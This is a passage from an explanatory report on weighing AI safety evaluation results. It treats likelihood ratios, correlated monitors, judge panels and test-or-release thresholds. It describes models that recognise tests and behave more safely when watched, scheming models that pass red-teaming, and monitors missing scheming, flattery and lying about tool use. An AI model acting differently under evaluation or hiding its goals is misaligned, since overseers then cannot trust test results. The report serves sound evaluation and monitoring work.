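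Models also mention tests without being asked. Souly and colleagues found such mentions in 36.3% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on and in 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model may have recognised just as many tests but mentioned fewer of them. Montoya and colleagues resampled their trained models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The models still used type hints more often in test-like settings, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model shows significant awareness of being evaluated but doesn't always say so.

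The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is mixed. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and the UK AI Security Institute examined open models on safety benchmarks. According to a summary in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the models mentioned a possible test in their reasoning in about 3–6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point. The effect may be even smaller, because models would often refuse prompts that look like tests anyway.

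A difference of one percentage point can still matter if harm is uncommon. If a model would answer 2% of harmful requests in real use, a one-point drop during testing would halve the harm rate that testers measure.

Other researchers alter the model directly. When Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that a situation was fake, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had little effect on other tests, according to Anthropic's report, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, which would then also protect against misuse in real use. By contrast, *A Model Organism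 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a dangerous model normally responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%. If the dangerous model recognises half the test prompts and answers all of those safely, its harm rate in the test is also 0.5%. A clean run then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many prompts the test includes.

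A dangerous model might instead recognise the test as a whole. The table starts with a test that catches 95% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones, and assumes that recognition doesn't change how safe models behave.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test and pass | A clean result divides the odds of danger by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 |
| 10% | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 |

The percentage in the table's first column is the share of dangerous models that would recognise the test and change their behaviour. The measurements above don't supply it because they describe ordinary models. A high rate of recognition therefore makes the value of a clean result uncertain, but doesn't show that it is zero. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too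 often for the results to be reliable.

A failed test can also be weaker evidence of danger when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If it would behave well in real use, the failure is a false alarm.

### Can red-teaming rule out scheming?

Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that passing red-teaming tests can't establish that a model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). He imagines a developer that initially puts the probability of scheming at 20% and wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of others. A model that isn't scheming would then pass 90% of the time and a scheming one 5% of the time, so a pass would divide the odds of scheming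 by a Bayes factor of 18, which Shlegeris rounds to 20. This would lower the probability of scheming to 1.4%.

Shlegeris thinks that red-teaming might provide a factor of 2, but that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach. A test that is right 90% of the time for both scheming and non-scheming models provides a factor of only 9, which leaves a 2.7% probability of scheming. To reach a factor of 20, the developer has to rule out every plausible way the test could miss a scheming model.

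Any chance that a test has a complete blind spot limits how much a pass can lower the odds that a model is scheming. If there is a 10% chance that the test can't distinguish scheming models from others, a pass can't divide those odds by more than 10. Suppose that a clean run on 915 prompts would otherwise divide the odds by 100. With the 10% chance of a blind spot, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, so the run divides the odds by only 9.2. Ten times as many prompts would raise that factor to about 10.

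Searching harder for bad behaviour can cause the opposite problem. Shlegeris expects that an intense enough search will find prompts that make almost any model behave badly, whether or not it is scheming. The search then succeeds about as often against models that aren't scheming as against those that are, as in the campaigns that succeed 90% and 85% of the time. He accepts that red-teaming could provide very strong evidence of scheming, because some actions would be hard to explain in any other way.

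The factor of 20 comes from the error rates in Shlegeris's example, but the factor a developer needs depends on its prior and K. With a 20% prior, it needs K/4, which is 12.5 when K is 50 and 7.5 when K is 30. With a 5% prior and a K of 50, it needs only 2.6. A defender of red-teaming can therefore argue that a developer that considers scheming improbable could act on a pass that Shlegeris would consider weak. This argument does not help when K is very large. With a 20% prior and a K of 1,000, the required factor is 250.

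The defender can also try to remove the most worrying blind spot by making tests realistic. Souly and colleagues took records of their institute's use of a coding agent and ran similar tasks in a simulated environment. The models were generally close to chance at identifying the simulated records, and the best was right 62% of the time. If a model can't tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test should be a fair sample of its behaviour in use. The number of trials would then be the main limit on the evidence, as in the calculation for a clean benchmark.

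The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use. But Souly and colleagues argue that if equally suspicious tasks occur in real use, models should treat those tasks as possible tests too, so the results could still be representative. Realistic tests are therefore more useful for tasks the model will actually perform than for rare opportunities to do serious harm, which may look like tests because they seldom occur in real use.

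A test can miss rare harms even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, because the test samples too few inputs. Shlegeris estimates that a developer could probably test a model on 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in use. A kind of harm that would happen ten times in use would then have only about a 1% chance of appearing in the test.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with models that recognize a test without saying so. Such access could reveal some blind spots, but the evaluators would still have to estimate the hit rate of their new methods. If the prior is 20%, K is 50 and the developer sees a 10% chance of a complete blind spot, a pass can divide the odds of danger by at most 10. Release requires dividing them by at least 12.5, so the developer should hold the model back even after a clean result.

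## Combining several correlated indicators

A developer whose single test provides too little evidence can run several tests and combine the results. If one indicator gives the result e₁ and another gives e₂, their joint likelihood ratio is

[P(e₁ | D) / P(e₁ | S)] × [P(e₂ | D, e₁) / P(e₂ | S, e₁)]

The likelihood ratio for two results together is the product of two factors. The first is the likelihood ratio of the first result alone. The second is the probability of the second result among dangerous cases that produced the first, divided by its probability among safe cases that produced the first. This equals the second result's ordinary likelihood ratio if the results are conditionally independent, meaning that in both groups the first result doesn't change the probability of the second. Without conditional independence, multiplying the ordinary likelihood ratios (or adding their logarithms)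 gives the wrong combined value, except in special cases where the dependence in the two groups cancels out.

Suppose three monitors raise the alarm, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are conditionally independent, the joint ratio is 125, which raises a 1% probability of danger to 56%. If the second and third monitors are copies of the first, the joint ratio is still 5, and the probability is only about 5%. Three monitors that run the same model with different instructions probably have a joint ratio between 5 and 125.

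### Correlation within each group

Any two good indicators are correlated overall, even if they are conditionally independent, because both tend to flag dangerous cases and pass safe ones. Suppose each of two conditionally independent indicators flags 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. In a test set where half the cases are dangerous, the correlation between their alarms is 0.64. If 1% of cases are dangerous, it is 0.07. Neither figure is a reason to discount the second alarm. To find out whether it is counting evidence twice, a developer has to measure the correlation separately among dangerous cases and among safe cases.

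The two correlations also have different effects. Each of the two indicators in the next table has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so a single alarm has a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Dependence between the indicators | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Two clean results divide the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|
| None in either group | 25 | 18 |
| They catch the same dangerous cases | 31 | 3.5 |
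| They flag the same safe cases | 4 | 21 |
| Both | 5 | 4.2 |

If every safe case that triggers the first indicator also triggers the second, but only 80% of dangerous cases that trigger the first do, two alarms are slightly weaker evidence of danger than one. This could happen if both monitors react to legitimate security work. Developers should therefore check for shared false alarms before acting on several alarms, and for shared misses before releasing a model after several clean results.

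### Correlated scores

For scores that follow normal curves, there is a simple formula. Suppose that k indicators all have the same separation d', a standard deviation of 1, and the same correlation r with each other within each group. Since the indicators are interchangeable, the best way to combine them is to average their scores. The gap between the dangerous and safe averages is still d', but the variance falls from 1 to [1 + (k − 1)r] / k. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives

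combined d'² = k × d'² / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) derives equations for the best performance a group of observers can achieve, given how well each member can detect a signal.

Five independent indicators with a separation of 1 each have a combined separation of 2.24. If r is 0.5, it is 1.29. Each added indicator helps less, because the square of the combined separation can't exceed d'²/r. With r at 0.5, the limit is a separation of 1.41, the same as for two independent indicators. In the worked example, a single test with a separation of 2 has an expected cost of 0.22 per model. A second test of the same quality lowers the expected cost to 0.11 if the tests are independent and to 0.17 if r is 0.5.

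To correct the joint likelihood ratio, the developer adds up the separate log likelihood ratios and divides the total by the same denominator, 1 + (k − 1)r. When r is 0.5, two results that each have a ratio of 5 have a joint ratio of about 8.5, rather than 25. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reach the same correction for two sources by treating each source's evidence as a collection of independent clues. If two equally informed sources share half their clues, each source's log likelihood ratio should get a weight of two thirds instead of one.

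When indicators are correlated, one that carries no information about danger by itself can improve the combination more than one that does. Suppose the first indicator has a separation of 2, the second has a separation of 1, and their correlation r is 0.5. The best weight for the second is then zero, and the combined separation stays at 2. If the second instead had a separation of 0, the best combination would have a separation of 2.31. The length of an agent's record might be such an indicator. If longer records get higher suspicion scores whether or not the agent is dangerous, subtracting part of the length from the score removes some of the noise.

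### How many judges a panel is worth

Dividing the combined d'² by a single indicator's d'² gives k / [1 + (k − 1)r], the number of independent indicators that would provide as much information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other data sets, the best model was more accurate than the majority.

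Using models from different companies doesn't solve this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This estimate is imprecise because each model made only about 30 errors on the 400 pairs of responses. The average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07.

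These correlations combine errors on all kinds of items, and none of the tasks involved detecting dangerous AI. A developer that wants to use the formula for its own monitors should measure r separately for dangerous and safe cases.

### Clustered prompts

Benchmark prompts can be correlated too, because their writers often produce many variations of a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur recommends a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of variations and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. This is the denominator of the correlated-score formula, with prompts in place of indicators. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. The 520 prompts in AdvBench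 would then be equivalent to 274 or 153 independent ones.

Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the formula for a clean run gives only a rough approximation, because the design effect corrects a variance, not a probability. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families, is more accurate. In the earlier example with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 independent prompts divided the odds of danger by about 14. If the prompts instead form 52 families of ten, with a ρ of 0.1 at both harm rates, the beta-binomial model gives a factor of about 6, and the rough approximation gives 4.

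Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful. The card gave the number of prompts, not the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate of harm per response, the figure that matters to users.

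### A shared blind spot

An average correlation can hide the most important kind of dependence, in which some dangerous systems pass every test for the same reason. Suppose 10% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones pass each of three tests. Passing one test has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so passing all three has a ratio of 1/729 if the tests are conditionally independent.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous systems pass all three tests for one common reason, for example because they recognise when someone is testing them. To keep each test's miss rate at 10%, the tests must miss 5.3% of the remaining dangerous systems, and those misses can still be independent. The share of dangerous systems that pass all three is then

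0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

Safe systems pass all three tests with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/15. A developer that looked only at each test's error rate would overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 50.

The likelihood ratio of a clean result can't be lower than the miss rate. If a share b of dangerous systems passes every test for a common reason, the whole set has a miss rate of at least b, however many tests it contains, so the likelihood ratio of a clean set is also at least b. With b at 5%, clean results can't divide the odds of danger by more than 20. Only a test that catches some of the dangerous systems that pass all the others can raise this limit.

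More tests with the same blind spot can even make a clean set less reassuring.

| Clean results | Odds of danger divided by, if independent | Odds of danger divided by, with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 729 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 11.8 |

After two clean results, 95% of the remaining dangerous systems are in the blind spot and are certain to pass the third test. Safe systems pass it only 90% of the time, so passing is now weak evidence of danger. If the prior is 20% and K is 50, the odds of danger must fall by a factor of 12.5 before release. Three clean results lower them enough, but five do not. One alarm in five tests would be more reassuring than none, since systems in the blind spot never raise an alarm. This assumes that false alarms occur at random, which a developer should check before relying on the conclusion. If safe systems that pass one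 test nearly always pass the others, additional tests have little effect in either direction.

Kohli's results contain a blind spot of about this size. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, fewer than one item would be expected to fool all nine, and unanimous answers would be right 99.99% of the time. For danger tests, b is much harder to measure. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 dangerous stand-ins, the same number needed for the miss rate of a single test, and these would have to include the kinds of danger that the tests are likely to miss.

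### Rules for combining alarms

The simplest rules for combining the indicators are to act when any of them raises an alarm, when a majority do, or only when all do. The table applies these rules to the same three tests, using the 1% prior and K = 50 from the worked example.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, independent | Hit rate, 5% blind spot | Cost per model, independent | Cost per model, 5% blind spot |
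|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Any alarm | 27.1% | 99.9% | 95.0% | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| All alarm | 0.1% | 72.9% | 80.8% | 0.136 | 0.097 |

The majority rule is best here, but that depends on the prior and K. If the tests are independent, the likelihood ratio is 1/729 for no alarms, 1/9 for one, 9 for two and 729 for three. The likelihood-ratio threshold is 1.98, so two alarms are enough. If one system in 10,000 were dangerous, the threshold would be about 200, and all three alarms would be needed. If the prior were 20%, the threshold would be 0.08, and one alarm would be enough. The blind spot lowers the hit rate of the any-alarm rule but raises that of the all-alarm rule, because the tests catch more of the same systems.

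These rules need no data to apply, but they treat strong and weak indicators alike. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best rule for combining separate yes-or-no decisions. For independent indicators, it adds

ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate) for each alarm

ln[(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)] for each clean result

and raises the combined alarm when the total exceeds the logarithm of the likelihood-ratio threshold. Take the narrow and broad tests from the previous section. If the narrow test raises the alarm and the broad one gives a clean result, the likelihood ratios are 100 and 0.033, which multiply to 3.3. That is above 1.98, so the developer should hold the model back.

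The weighted rule requires each indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which can come from separate studies. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these rates aren't always available, and proposes estimating them during use by comparing each detector's decisions with the combined decision of the others. This method has a serious weakness for danger tests, because if the indicators all miss the same dangerous systems, it counts those misses as correct.

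The best cutoff for an indicator used alone may be a poor one when it is combined with others. For example, three independent indicators with a false-alarm rate of 9% each have a combined rate of about 25% if any one alarm is enough to flag the system. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews how to choose the cutoffs and the combining rule together. If the observations are conditionally independent, each indicator should still apply a threshold to its own likelihood ratio, but finding the best thresholds is hard. There are 168 possible combining rules for four indicators and 7,581 for five, even counting only rules in which an additional alarm never turns an alarm into a pass. If the observations are dependent, a simple threshold may no longer be best for each indicator, and finding the optimum is generally intractable.

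Combining decisions from fixed detectors is easier, but allowing for every possible dependence takes a lot of data. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated decisions, using the correlations between pairs, triples and all larger groups of indicators. Ten indicators have 1,013 such correlations among dangerous cases and another 1,013 among safe ones, far more than anyone could estimate from a few dozen dangerous stand-ins.

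A practical compromise is to fit a simpler model, such as a logistic regression, to the indicators' scores. This requires results from all the indicators on the same cases, both dangerous and safe. The fitted weights account for overlap between indicators, at least on average. If the proportion of dangerous cases in the data differs from the real base rate, the developer also has to correct the resulting probability.

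Kohli concludes that correlation between judges limits a panel's accuracy more than the method of combining their verdicts does. Even when given the correct answers, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent votes. But those methods mainly weight judges by their individual reliability. Kohli also found that wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on items that every model got wrong, although contradiction was correct for only 16.5% of items. A model fitted to the judges' joint results could learn to discount a unanimous verdict of "contradiction", which weighting individual judges cannot do.

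More independent information doesn't guarantee a more accurate result when the rule for combining judgments is crude. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. A majority vote gives equal weight to a judge that is right two thirds of the time and one that is right nine times out of ten. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose between combining rules. On eight other data sets, their method selected a plain majority every time, so more elaborate rules may rarely be worth the effort for panels of this kind.

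### More guards or different detectors

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared adding more monitors of the same kind with adding different ones. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as scheming, extreme flattery and lying about the use of software tools. They measured how many of those failures each method caught when its cutoff was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

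A single guard model caught 38.8% of the failures on average, while an ensemble that used the highest score from five guards caught 37.0%. Feng and colleagues explain that the guards' outputs were so correlated that the ensemble behaved like a single model. Taking the highest score is also a form of the any-alarm rule, so the cutoff has to be stricter to keep false alarms at 1%.

Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text to the single guard raised the figure to 44.8%. These figures come from a comparison of several false-alarm rates; the main results give 37.1% for the ensemble and 45.7% for the guard with both detectors. One detector measures how well a language model trained on safe conversations can predict the text. The other measures how far the guard's internal activations are from those produced by safe training conversations. Neither measures danger directly, so they can catch failures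 that the guards misclassify. In one family of models, the smallest guard with both detectors caught slightly more than a guard 20 times its size without them.

The improvement varied with the type of misbehavior and the cutoff. In the main results, the hit rate for jailbreaks rose from 46% to 70%, but for insecure code it rose only from 0% to 0.6%, so all three methods missed nearly all the insecure code. When the false-alarm rate was 0.5%, adding both detectors raised the average hit rate only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

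The new detectors also produced a new kind of false alarm. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data had not prepared the detectors for. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard combined with the detector based on internal activations flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to that detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%. An operator can correct such errors with a few examples once it has found them, but a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations doesn't guarantee a similar rate on unfamiliar ones.

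### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019), among others, that documented it in how people form beliefs. In their own model, a worker has some evidence and then sees an AI system's recommendation. If the two overlap heavily and the worker adds them together, a weak AI system can make the worker less accurate. For example, a worker who is right 76.0% of the time alone drops to 75.2% with help from an AI system that is right 67% of the time alone, if the worker already knows 90% of the AI system's evidence.

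This loss is small because, in the model, the two answers are equally likely beforehand and both errors are equally bad, so the likelihood-ratio threshold is 1. If two equally good sources overlap, double counting exaggerates the strength of the combined evidence but never changes which side it favours. Double counting can still change the decision when the threshold is far from 1. Suppose two reviewers each report a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, and half their evidence is the same. Together, the reports divide the odds of danger by about 8.5, but someone who treats them as independent will divide the odds by 25. If release requires the odds to fall by a factor of at least 12.5, that person will release a system that should be held back.

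Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the help. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap. Too little trust was a larger problem, as people gave the AI system's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so people had little opportunity to count evidence twice. Reviewers who read the outputs of several similar monitors could face much more overlap. According to the model, distrust of the AI system can partly protect people who neglect correlation, so training reviewers to trust their monitors more could make some of their decisions worse.

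Treating correlated votes as independent can also produce too many significant results in statistical tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 items and tested whether ten AI judges significantly preferred one set of responses to another. For one category of items, the result was significant in 79% of panels when all 1,000 votes were counted as independent, but in only 52% when each item was counted once.

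## When a further test is worth running

A developer that has combined all its results may still be able to run one more test before it decides. The extra test costs money and delays the release, so it is worth running only if it improves the decision enough to justify both. Medicine has a well-developed theory of this choice, because doctors must often choose between treating a patient, leaving the patient alone, and ordering another test first.

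### The treatment threshold

In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor who can't test any further should treat it. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, gives their answer as

treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

where H is the net harm of treating someone healthy and B is the net benefit of treating someone ill. Dividing the top and bottom by H gives 1 / (1 + B/H). B/H is the cost ratio K, so the treatment threshold is the action probability under another name.

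For a safe and effective treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia, the threshold may be below 10%. The primer also describes patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye needed for the definitive test. Many doctors say they would give such a patient anti-clotting drugs if the probability of a clot were as low as 5–10%.

### Two thresholds for testing

Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). For an AI developer, let p be the probability of danger, h the test's hit rate, f its false-alarm rate and t the cost of running it. Compared with passing the model untested, the other two options have these expected gains:

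hold untested: p × B − (1 − p) × H

test and follow the result: p × h × B − (1 − p) × f × H − t

Passing and testing are equally good when the second line is zero. Testing and holding are equally good when the two lines are equal. Solving each condition for p gives two thresholds:

testing threshold = (f × H + t) / (f × H + h × B)

test-treatment threshold = [(1 − f) × H − t] / [(1 − f) × H + (1 − h) × B]

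The developer should run the test and follow the result if the probability that the model is dangerous lies between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Otherwise it should skip the test, passing the model if the probability is below that range and holding it back if the probability is above it.

In the worked example, B is 50 and H is 1. Suppose an evaluation has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and costs 0.05 to run, a twentieth of the cost of a false alarm. The testing threshold is 0.15/45.1, or 0.33%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.85/5.9, or 14.4%. Without the evaluation, the developer would switch from passing to holding at 1.96%.

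A model with a 1% probability of danger is inside the testing band. Releasing it untested has an expected cost of 0.50. Running the evaluation reduces the expected cost of errors to 0.149. Adding 0.05 for the evaluation itself brings the total to 0.199, so the evaluation is worth running.

The range of probabilities in which a further test is worth running depends on the stakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of doctors who decided whether to treat imaginary HIV patients for tuberculosis. For a hospital patient in a stable condition, the doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of about 80%. If a rapid genetic test is available, that threshold makes testing worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis is between 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold was 3.4% and the testing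 range was 0.08% to 23%. The doctors may have wanted much more certainty before treating the stable patient because that patient could still be treated a week later.

### A result that would change the decision

A test has decision value only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does. The next table applies this to the evaluation, with the action probability at 1.96%.

| Probability of danger before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm | Best decision without the test | Net value of the test |
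|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.9% | Pass | −0.050 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 8.3% | Pass | 0.301 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 32% | Hold | 0.555 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 69% | Hold | −0.050 |

In the first row, even an alarm leaves the probability below 1.96%, so the developer should release the model whatever the result. In the last row, even a clean result leaves it above 1.96%. In both cases the developer wastes the 0.05 it spends on the evaluation. (When the cost of a miss is extremely large, nearly every test ends up in the position of the last row.)

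A company rule that every alarm must lead to a hold would make matters worse in the first row. The false alarms would add more loss than the rare hits would prevent, so the developer would lose 0.055 per model in addition to the cost of the evaluation. Apart from what it costs, extra information can harm a decision-maker only if they aren't free to ignore it, as under this rule.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a medical case like the one in the last row. A man with typical angina (chest pain on exertion) has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment well below 76%, so for them the test has no diagnostic use. If the pain is less typical, the probability starts at about two thirds, and a normal result lowers it to about 41%. That could change the decision of a doctor whose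 treatment threshold was 50%.

According to the primer, patients benefit most from testing when the probability of disease is intermediate, and also when it is close to the treatment threshold. These can be very different probabilities. In the AI example, a developer that considers danger and safety equally likely is as uncertain as it can be about the model. But a clean result would lower the probability of danger only to 10%, which is still too high to pass the model, so the developer should hold it back without running the evaluation. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that a test with fixed error rates is most valuable when the probability equals the treatment threshold. At that point the developer is indifferent between passing the model and holding it back, so any relevant evidence can decide the choice.

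A test that could change the decision is worth running only if the change would do enough good. If a rival has already published a similar model, as in the earlier example, B falls from 50 to 5. The testing threshold then rises from 0.33% to 3.3%, so the evaluation is no longer worth running for a model with a 1% probability of danger.

### Dearer and weaker tests

The testing band narrows as the test becomes more expensive.

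| Cost of the evaluation | Test between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22% and 15.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.33% and 14.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.89% and 10.2% |
| 0.60 | 1.55% and 5.1% |
| 0.78 | 1.95% and 2.0% |
| 0.80 | Never |

The two thresholds meet at the action probability, where the test is most valuable. Its value there, before subtracting its cost, is

(h − f) × B × H / (B + H)

In the example this is 0.784, so the evaluation is not worth running at any prior if it costs more than that. Even a perfect test would be worth at most 0.98, slightly less than the cost of holding back one safe model. The limit is this low, even though a miss costs 50, because a developer that is very worried about danger can always hold the model back untested. The most a test can save that developer is the cost of an unnecessary hold.

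A weaker test also narrows the band. If the cost stays at 0.05 but the hit rate falls to 70% and the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the band runs from 1.0% to 4.1%. With rates of 60% and 40%, it runs from 1.5% to 2.7%. It disappears when the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by less than about five percentage points.

Youden's index, h − f, was a poor guide to choosing a cutoff, but it does measure a test's value when the prior probability equals the action probability. At other priors, the two error rates have different weights. Suppose the narrow test from earlier (20% hits, 0.2% false alarms) and the broad one (98% and 40%) each cost 0.05. When K is 50, the narrow test is better at priors between 0.5% and 1.0%, and the broad one is better between 1.0% and 34%. At low priors, the developer needs a strong reason to hold a model back, and only an alarm on the narrow test provides one.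 The developer needs a strong reason to release a model when the prior is high, which only a clean result on the broad test provides.

All these bands assume that the test reports only an alarm or a clean result, with a fixed cutoff. Suppose instead that a test costing 0.05 produces a score with a separation d' of 2. With the cutoff fixed at 1, the test is worth running at priors between about 0.5% and 9%. If the developer can choose the best cutoff for each prior, the band widens to about 0.3% to 48%. At a high prior, a very low score can still justify release, whereas knowing only that the score was below 1 could not. If an outside evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail", its test may therefore be useless to a developer with a high prior, even if the score itself would be valuable.

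### Net benefit and decision curves

The thresholds so far fix K and vary the prior. An evaluator comparing tests for many developers often has the opposite problem, because the developers may agree about the base rate but disagree about K. Vickers and Elkin addressed this problem for medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure is

net benefit = hit rate × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) / K

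The first term is the share of all cases that are true alarms. The second is the share that are false alarms, divided by K to put it in the same unit. Passing everything has a net benefit of zero. Multiplying net benefit by B gives the expected saving compared with passing everything, so for a given K, net benefit ranks tests exactly as expected cost does. Böttcher and Felder trace the idea to 1884, when Charles Peirce calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts as the gain from correct predictions minus the loss from false ones.

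*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates net benefit with an invented study of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. One man in ten has the aggressive kind. A further test finds 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 100 men, it leads to 4 useful biopsies and 9 unnecessary ones. If missing a cancer is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the 9 unnecessary biopsies cancel out one useful one, so the net benefit is 3 detected cancers per 100 men.

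A decision curve plots net benefit against the action probability. The table gives points on the curves for the three AI tests, assuming a base rate of 1% and ignoring the cost of the tests. Net benefit is given as the number of dangerous models caught per 10,000 tested, after subtracting the false alarms.

| Policy | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 200 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action probability | 9.1% | 1.96% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
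| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold everything | −890 | −98 | 51 | 90 |
| Narrow test | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Evaluation | −9 | 70 | 85 | 89 |
| Broad test | −298 | 19 | 78 | 94 |

The evaluation is the best policy for any K between about 14 and 370, so developers whose estimates of K range from 20 to 300 could agree to use it without settling on a value. If some put K at 10 or 1,000, no single policy is best under every estimate. At K = 10, the evaluation is worse than no test, because an alarm raises the probability of danger only to 8.3%, below the action probability of 9.1%.

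To include the cost of testing, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. If an evaluation costs 0.05 and finding a dangerous model is worth 50, the answer is 1,000. The developer then subtracts 1 in 1,000, or 10 per 10,000 models, from the net benefit. When K is 50, this lowers the evaluation's net benefit from 70 to 60 per 10,000 models.

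Net benefit also reveals errors in predicted probabilities that don't affect the area under the ROC curve. If a model's predicted probabilities are all ten times too low, the ranking of cases and the area are unchanged, but a patient whose real risk is 40% would be told it was 4%. Vickers and colleagues cite a model for prostate biopsies that did worse than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk.

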